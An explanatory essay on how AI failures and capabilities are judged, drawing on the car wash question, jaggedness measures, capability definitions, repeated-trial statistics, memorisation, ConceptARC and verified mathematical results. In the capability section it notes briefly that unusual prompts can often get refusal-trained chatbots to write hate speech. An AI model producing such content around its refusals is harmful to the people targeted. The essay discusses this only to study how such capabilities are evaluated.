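# Explaining when and why AI systems fail: theories, taxonomies and counterexamples

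## How AI failures are reported, and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI system fails when its output does not meet a standard that people have set for it, such as giving a correct answer or producing a program that runs. Researchers, journalists and users often report such failures and use them to argue about what AI can do. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The arguments are hard to settle because these programs succeed at some very difficult tasks but fail at some very easy ones.

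In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if someone wants to wash a car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many models through one gateway. On a single try, 42 models answered "walk". Over ten repeats, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did.

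In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

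The two events are nine months apart and involve different models, so they do not show a single system doing both things. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models that always answered "drive". The newest models still sometimes get easy questions wrong. Four days after the proof, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 18 models on 544 elementary questions. The five highest-scoring models got 96% to 98% right when asked once, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants of a question.

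Euny Hong, in IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, found that people on social media drew opposite conclusions from the car wash answers. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent, while AI's defenders blamed the questioners for leaving out information. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told Hong that the models that failed were mostly small or had their "thinking" setting switched off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more general sceptical case in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. She argues that bizarre and inconsistent errors show that whatever internal picture of the world these models have, it is not like a person's.

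People also disagreed about the theorem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the problem was the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI that people had most often named in advance. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Understanding AI presented both this view and another, that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

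Part of the disagreement comes from people using different products. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, made this point in April 2026, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. One group judges AI by the silly mistakes of free chatbots, another by the strongest paid models' work on code and mathematics, and the two talk past each other. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, since people who agree on every fact about the Riemann proof still disagree about what it shows.

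### Language models, training and tests

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. Mitchell's example in The Yale Review is an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he… "Deserved" or "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

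The model learns these probabilities through next-word training. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text, one passage at a time, with the next word hidden. The model predicts the word, and a separate program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

Predicting the next token can take skill. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". The first 16 tokens of a sentence describe the scrambled board, and each later one names the next tile to move,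 until the full stop. A model that predicts the next token in this language is therefore predicting the next move. If its predictions solved any scrambled board, one could fairly argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle.

Later training turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In one kind, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers use their preferences to adjust the model. In another, the model works through thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Both are forms of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Metz (2026) explains in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that the second kind works well for mathematics and code, but less well for creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad are harder to define.

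Training on checkable problems also changes how models arrive at answers. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), observes that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, which looks to people like reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model with this training that writes out such steps before answering. All major general-purpose models now go through this training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

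A prompt is the text that a model receives, including the user's question and any instructions the user or a developer adds. Its wording can greatly affect whether the model answers correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a 100-metre version of the car wash question, using six different prompts with 20 trials each. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. It answered correctly in 85% of trials when the prompt required it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, but in only 30% when the prompt instead supplied facts about the car and where it was parked.

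A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. GSM-8K has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has several hundred mathematics problems that go up to research level. Some benchmarks sample a subject broadly, while others are designed to find failures. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions in which a plan full of numbers depends on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They used a strong model's answers to select questions that produced failures. The best of the 12 models they then tested avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues state that the set exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

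### What counts as a failure

A failure is a departure from a stated standard. The standard must be stated because the same output can meet one standard and miss another. In Wunderlich's single-run test, Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive". The reason it gave was that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them takes energy. This output passes if the standard is only the right answer, but fails if the reason must also support the answer, because the argument omits the fact that the car has to be there.

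A third standard requires the right answer every time. When Wunderlich ran the question ten more times, Sonar wrote the same essay about food and energy and concluded "walk" in every run. Someone who checked only the final answer of the first run would have counted Sonar among the 11 models that passed.

An AI system's answers can also be compared with people's. Wunderlich had a polling firm put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", the correct answer. GPT-5 chose it in seven runs out of ten. A headline could accurately say that GPT-5 did about as well as the average respondent, or that it failed a one-step problem three times in ten.

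Li and colleagues also point out that even the plain answer "drive" is ambiguous. A model may give it because the car must be at the car wash, or because driving is its usual answer to questions of this type. Both models get full marks if only the original question is scored, so Li and colleagues change the errand to tell them apart. If the user is only going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is the sensible choice, and a model that still answers "drive" is wrong.

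People also disagree about which standard is fair. Some users thought a good assistant would have asked why the person was going to the car wash. Hay replied in IBM Think that constant questions of this kind would quickly become annoying. People who call the answer "walk" a failure assume that the model should work out the purpose of the trip without asking. That seems reasonable here, where the question states the purpose, but less reasonable where the user has left it open.

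### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the uneven ability of a system that does hard tasks well but fails at some that people find easy. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term's origin. In September 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues posted a paper on how AI affects knowledge workers. It described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. On 25 July 2024 Karpathy put forward "jagged intelligence" as his own coinage. His example was that leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

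Jaggedness is a practical nuisance because people are used to a different pattern of error. Schneier and Sanders observe in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders thought language models' errors were spread much more evenly and came with no loss of confidence. The claim about even spread now looks too strong. On the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues set in 2026, 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. An earlier result fits the same pattern. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, put the best model's accuracy at reading analogue clocks at 50.1%,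 compared with 90.1% for people.

Whether a system counts as jagged depends on what one compares it with. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose measuring jaggedness relative to human performance. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, at three standard deviations for example, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. A model that was above or below the human average by the same number of standard deviations on every task would score zero.

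Morris and colleagues use two tasks only to illustrate the method, as two are far too few to characterise a model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 units above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, which lowered the index to 0.91, mainly because it did better on the puzzles. The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline came from experts, and against ordinary adults the same result would presumably be further above average and make the model look more jagged. The paper notes that people have uneven skills too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human average would count as smooth.

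### Three ways of characterising a failure

Jaggedness describes a pattern but can't be used to predict where the next failure will occur. People have tried to say more about failures in three ways.

There are three ways to report AI failures. The first is to collect examples. An example becomes a counterexample when someone offers it against a claim that a system has a certain capability, which is roughly a task the system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions. The second is to sort failures into named kinds, or failure modes, such as inventing a source or overlooking a condition. A scheme of failure modes is called a failure taxonomy. The third is to explain failures with a theory that derives both failures and successes from stated factors and predicts what will happen in untried cases.

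Researchers have collected, sorted and explained the car wash answer. Wunderlich collected 42 answers of "walk" from 53 models. Wu and colleagues sorted the answer as a case of "salience bias", in which a conspicuous detail, such as a distance, draws the model away from something the task requires. They also divided the related traps in their benchmark into four kinds. Li and colleagues explained the answer as the sum of two influences: a pull towards walking that weakens as the distance grows, and a roughly constant push towards driving when the car is needed. On this account, a model that answers "walk" at 50 metres should switch to "drive" when the car wash is far enough away.

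## What it means to say a system can do something, and what one success shows

How strongly a counterexample counts against a claim depends on what the claim means. "This model can add two-digit numbers" might mean that the model once gave a correct sum, that it gives the correct sum nearly every time someone asks it for 23 + 34, or that it does this for any pair of two-digit numbers, however people phrase the question. On its own, one transcript of a correct answer proves only the first of these.

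### Once, reliably, or across a whole class

A single success shows that a system can do something, but only in a weak sense. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal chances for each. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of producing any answer that a language model gives. In this weak sense, it "can" write a correct proof, but this isn't useful to know, because people who ask what a model can do usually want to know what they can expect from it next time.

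A system can also succeed reliably on one question without succeeding across a class of questions. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances, and EQUATION calculates the distance from the law of gravity. On a test made up mostly of times in the table, LOOK-UP might get 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because EQUATION ignores air resistance. Asking the same questions again would not change either score. But on a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION still gives a good prediction.

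Anyone who claims that a system can do a class of tasks has to say how wide the class is. Chen and colleagues point out that even EQUATION's good results leave this open. If it predicts well for objects in a vacuum, it may "understand" falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow the answer, but a claim about an ability always goes beyond the tested cases.

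### Capability as success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin begin with the view they think most AI researchers hold, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. Background conditions are everything around the model that affects its output, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for picking the next token. The view allows for a model that fails under one prompt and succeeds under another, but it also wrongly counts coincidences as abilities.

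In their example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries and gets every one right. He may have seen these vases before and memorised their labels. He may be separating vases in good condition from vases in bad condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Or he may be guessing and getting lucky. In each of these cases, his perfect score doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

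To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition that philosophers have long used to analyse human abilities: a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. They say a model is "trying" to do X when the aim of doing X best explains its output, meaning that this explanation best predicts what the model would output if the input were different. They don't claim that the model has intentions or a will. On their account, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions when it tries.

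This gives evaluators a test they can carry out. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator first makes a change that matters to addition, such as replacing 23 with 24, which should change the output. The evaluator then makes a change that does not matter, such as writing "the sum of 23 and 34", which should leave the output the same. A model that passes both checks counts as trying to add. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would answer 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34, so adding would not explain its output. The gift-card version of the car wash question is the same kind of check, because it changes whether the errand needs the car.

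In a full evaluation, the evaluator decides in advance how to test whether the model was trying. They then ask it many questions under several sets of conditions and discard the outputs that fail the test. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

The extra condition is most useful for models that refuse requests. Chatbots trained to refuse to write hate speech mostly do refuse, but users can often get round this with an unusual prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training makes the model try less often but doesn't change what happens when it does try. An evaluator who scored every refusal as a failure would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't produce hate speech. The condition also separates two ways prompts help. Giving a model a few solved examples makes it more likely to attempt the right task, while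 asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task.

### What the definition leaves open

The most obvious objection is that "some set of background conditions" lets the evaluator search for a prompt that makes the model look capable, including one that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that copies the answer out of its prompt isn't trying to solve the problem, so the success doesn't count. This reply is harder to apply to prompts that help a great deal without giving the answer away. For example, one of Jo's prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the car wash question from zero to 85%. If 85% is reliable enough, the model already had the capability during the 20 trials in which it received only the question and failed every time.

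An ordinary user would find that claim strange. Harding and Sharadin therefore allow for a narrower kind of ability, tied to the conditions in which people will actually use the model. In this sense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not answer the car wash question for someone who simply typed it in. Both statements are true, but people who leave out the conditions can keep arguing about which is right.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little more on examples, raises the same difficulty. It can often get a model to do something new, but it is unclear whether this brings out a capability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, because fine-tuning and ordinary training differ only in amount. They add that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model had the capability,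 and they suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the amount of computing the fine-tuning took. This measure is sensible, but it doesn't include a threshold for deciding when fine-tuning has taught the model something new.

What a model can do also depends on what counts as the model. A commercial chatbot includes hidden instructions and filters that block some outputs. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and treat the rest as background conditions. If a filter caught every piece of hate speech, the network could still write it, but the chatbot could not. A safety researcher worried about someone stealing the network would need to know what the network can write, while a parent worried about the chatbot would need to know what it can write with the filter in place.

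The definition also doesn't say how often a model must succeed to do something "reliably". Harding and Sharadin think the threshold depends on the capability, and that for something harmful, such as hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation at all. They also warn that a high success rate means less when the evaluator has discarded most of the outputs as non-attempts. The test for what counts as an attempt may also discard real mistakes. A model that adds badly might answer 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34. Because its output didn't respond to a relevant change in the input, the evaluator would discard the case and never count the error. Fixing the test in advance stops evaluators from discarding mistakes on purpose, but they may still do so by accident.

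The most technical objection concerns a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can handle this by borrowing an amendment from work on human abilities, which says that a model is able to do X only if there is something it is actually likely to do that would result in X. For a language model, "likely" can mean the probability it gives to the relevant outputs.

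Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying also has limits. It can't separate two explanations that predict the same outputs for every input. And for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the right output, so there are almost no irrelevant changes to make. In such cases, researchers may have to look inside the model.

These points mean that the claim "the model can do X" is incomplete without the conditions and the success rate, but they don't refute the analysis.

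### How much one success says about the success rate

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding at a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails each attempt with probability 1 − *p*, so it fails all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this to derive the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which researchers call pass@k. The chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts is *p*^*k*, which they call pass^k. The values for eight attempts are as follows.

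| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will probably succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed on all eight in only about one of every 390,000 such sets. A model that is right 90% of the time will fail at least once in eight attempts more than half the time.

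The number of attempts therefore matters to anyone who sees only the success. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model's success rate is 90% or 20%. If the person who posted the success made a single attempt, that result is 4.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so it is useful evidence. If they were prepared to try up to eight times and post whatever worked, a success is only 1.2 times as likely at the higher rate, so it is very weak evidence. The same problem can arise even when nobody hides failed attempts. If a thousand users each ask a model the same question once, and the model succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of them will almost certainly get a right answer and have a transcript worth posting.

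Published research has a milder form of the problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents to repair faults in real software. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in steps. When they ran the same agent on the same 500 tasks ten times, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores varied even with the setting that should remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers often rely on a single run and too rarely say how many runs a score is based on. One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. Someone could accurately say that it solves about half the tasks or fewer than one in six, depending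 on whether they require one success or five.

That agent used a fairly small model, but Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a similar gap in stronger ones. They built 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program checks that the agent made the right changes and no others. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.50% of its attempts, but it solved only 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time, or about one in eight of those it had solved at least once.

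The formula holds for a single task, so it would be a mistake to put Claude Opus 5's average across tasks into it. With *p* at 66.5%, the formula gives about a 0.03% chance of 20 successes in a row, but Li, Ko and colleagues measured 47.53%. The average hides how tasks differ. On a test with two tasks, a model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50%, and so does a model that solves each of them half the time. Over eight attempts at each task, the first model solves one task every time, while the second is very unlikely to solve either task all eight times. A success is therefore stronger evidence of reliability when it comes from a model like the first, but telling the two kinds of model apart requires repeating the tasks.

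A success on a single attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts rule out rates below about 74%, so any one of the five models that answered "drive" in all ten of Wunderlich's runs might still get the question wrong one time in five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every attempt succeeds, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, but this does not establish that the model always succeeds.

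### Right answers from memory

Repeating a question shows how reliably a model answers it, but not why the model gets it right. A model that has memorised the answer can answer correctly every time.

A language model's training text often includes the questions that researchers later use to test it. Harding and Sharadin cite an evaluation of how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, reasons about cause and effect. The researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of one standard test set. Melanie Mitchell describes a less obvious form of this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture. The training text may not contain the exact question but may contain others so similar that the model can piece the answer together from them. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term she takes from the computer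 scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.

The remedy is to ask questions that could not have been in the training text. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?", on which GPT-3 had done about as well as people. They asked the same kind of question using made-up alphabets, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. These models are now old, so the result is not evidence about current ones, but it shows how a high score on familiar items can overstate a general ability.

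Relying on memory isn't always a defect. Kevin could do well at an auction house that only handles vases he has seen before. His employer's only mistake would be to think he could also judge new ones.

### Clever Hans and the right answer by the wrong route

A system can also get answers right by a method unrelated to the ability people credit it with. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify the composers of musical pieces. As Mitchell recounts in her lecture, observers first suspected that the trainer was signaling to him, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

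The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by 1907. He changed the conditions one at a time and discovered that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. People made slight expressions as the count reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. The expressions were involuntary, so Hans could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to keep it still.

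Hans succeeded often and not by luck, so repeating the original show would only have made the case for his arithmetic look stronger. Pfungst in effect applied Harding and Sharadin's test when he varied what the questioner knew and whether Hans could see a face. Neither is relevant to a sum, but changing them changed Hans's answers, so arithmetic was not the best explanation of his tapping.

### The ConceptARC study

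Mitchell's group looked for the same problem in AI models by asking them to explain their answers. The test comes from ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet created in 2019 to measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on one set of these puzzles, and many people took this as a breakthrough in abstract reasoning.

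*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a simpler version of ARC, with 480 items built around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". At the time, people did far better on it than any program. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC. For each item, the model had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted these rules by hand, along with rules from the human participants in the 2023 study, into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

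In one item the intended rule is to output whichever colour is in the middle of the grid. The models received each grid as numbers, with a different number for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer, so a test that scores only the output grid would mark it correct. But the numbers are arbitrary, and swapping a few colours can make the rule return the wrong one.

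In the results below, the models received the grids as numbers, were allowed a medium amount of reasoning, and could write and run programs.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| People | 73% | 74.0%, or 91.1% leaving out unclassifiable rules |

When only the grids were scored, o3 did slightly better than people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's.

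The comparison with people is less certain than these figures suggest. For 18.8% of their correct grids, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If the intended rule was as common among these grids as among the rest, it produced 91% of correct human grids. If it produced none of them, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as the models'. The true figure is probably closer to 91%, since people who leave a box blank have often still solved the puzzle in the ordinary way, but the data can't confirm this. People also saw coloured pictures instead of code numbers, so the numbers couldn't mislead them. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on the numbers. They reply that they are disputing the claim that models reason like people, which others had based on high scores on these same numbers.

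The model might also have made up its stated rule after producing the grid. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with its grid. The two agreed more than 90% of the time, even when both were wrong. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence, though not proof, of how the models reached their answers.

o3 stated the intended rule on about 57% of all items and on 73% of the items where its grid was correct, so one correct grid is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that o3 found the intended rule. Finding the rule once also does not mean that the model will find it again. When the researchers ran 48 items three times, each model's rule fell into the same category on all three runs for only about 55% of the items. These percentages describe models from 2025, since Beger and colleagues tested no newer ones.

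Beger and colleagues say that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Someone who only wants this puzzle solved has no reason to care which rule the model used, but the rule matters to someone who takes the solution as a sign that the model will also solve other puzzles about middles, insides or outsides. People can also make the opposite error and take a wrong answer as a sign that the model missed the intended rule. When the models received pictures, they often stated the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid.

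### Successes that anyone can check

One success is weaker evidence of a general ability if other attempts went unreported, or if the system had memorised the answer or reached it by an unintended route. These problems cast much less doubt on whether the system succeeded that one time, and none if people can check the result for themselves. The best recent example comes from mathematics.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If the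 determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together never end up in the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the counterexample out on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

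- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the three points by hand, and checking the determinant takes only a little longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

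Here it doesn't matter how many times Alpöge and Claude failed first, or what route they took. If UNIFORM had typed the same three formulas by chance, the conjecture would still be false. One success is enough because the claim is about the formulas, which anyone can check. The same is true of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, except that checking it takes a computer.

How much one success shows about a system depends on how likely that success was without the ability in question. One ConceptARC item had only two plausible answers, so a solver that hadn't grasped the concept would still be right about half the time. The Jacobian counterexample was much harder to find by chance. Tao notes that for the determinant of a map like this to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought it highly unlikely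 that anyone could find such a map by brute force. The model also couldn't have copied a published answer, since mathematicians knew of no counterexample. Luck and memory are therefore poor explanations, and whatever Alpöge and Claude did together must have included some real mathematical skill.

The success doesn't show how to divide the credit between them. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge, in announcing the result, also thanked Akhil Mathew for prompting the question. The success rate is also unknown, because the map alone doesn't show how many other conjectures people had given the model without result, or how often it would find this counterexample if it started again. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables, the most closely related problem.

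One success also reveals little about how a system handles easier questions. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after the discovery. Asked whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared, Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. The post does not give the model's version, but the most likely reason for the error is that its training text was older than the news. The error is not evidence against the model's mathematical ability, but a user who had heard about the counterexample and trusted Claude on the history of the problem would have come away with a false answer.

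Whether the unknown success rate matters depends on what people want from the system. If they need only one success and can check each result easily, a low rate may be good enough. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, and a mathematician with a proof checker can throw the other attempts away. A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs to know the chance that the agent gets every one right, because each wrong attempt may send money to the wrong person before anyone has checked it.

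## What one failure shows

If a supplier claims that its refund agent never makes a mistake, one refund paid to the wrong person refutes the claim, however many correct refunds came before it. But people who say that a model can do something rarely mean that it never fails. If they mean that it succeeds nine times in ten, they should expect about one failure in every ten attempts. If a model is tried once and fails, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above 95%.

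Repeating the test shows whether the failure is rare, but a model can fail every time for a reason unrelated to the capability being tested.

### The assumptions behind a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can multiply, and sends it a photograph of a handwritten sum. The evaluator expects the right answer if the model can multiply (C), if it reads the digits correctly (A1) and if it has room to write out its working (A2). The prediction has this form:

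*If C and A1 and A2, then the model succeeds.*

When the model fails, at least one of C, A1 and A2 is false, but the evaluator can't tell which from logic alone. Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in 1906, arguing that an experiment never tests one hypothesis by itself. A1 and A2 are auxiliary assumptions. Anything that makes one of them false, such as smudged ink or a short output limit, is an auxiliary factor.

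The failure is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. If a model that can't multiply gets such problems wrong 95% of the time, and a model that can multiply gets them wrong 10% of the time because a digit is occasionally unreadable, then a failure is 9.5 times as likely from the model that can't. If the handwriting is so bad that even a capable model would fail 90% of the time, a failure is only about 1.06 times as likely from the model that can't, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from it.

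Sceptics about AI often argue from failures. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a model has a capability, it should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough, so if it fails at one such task, people should be less confident that it has the capability. The philosophers accept this form of argument, but they point out that it doesn't work if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capability.

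A single failure is stronger evidence against a broader claim. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, count a model as competent only if it correctly answers every problem in a family that follows one rule, at any size and in every equivalent wording. Each of their problems describes a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in shuffled order, and the model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A single statement that mentions either person is enough to answer. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 77.5% of the time in the original wording, but it answered correctly in both that wording and an equivalent one, such as "Bob is behind Amy", only 56.8% of the time.

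These failures refute the claim that GPT-4.1 applies the rule everywhere. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that they don't show whether the model went wrong in finding the statement, reading it or drawing the conclusion. The standard is also severe. A person searching 1,023 shuffled statements would presumably make mistakes too, and few people would conclude that the person didn't understand what "in front of" means.

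### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) adapts the distinction so that it doesn't assume a model knows anything. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who lacks competence can still perform well by cheating, and one who knows the subject can panic and perform badly.

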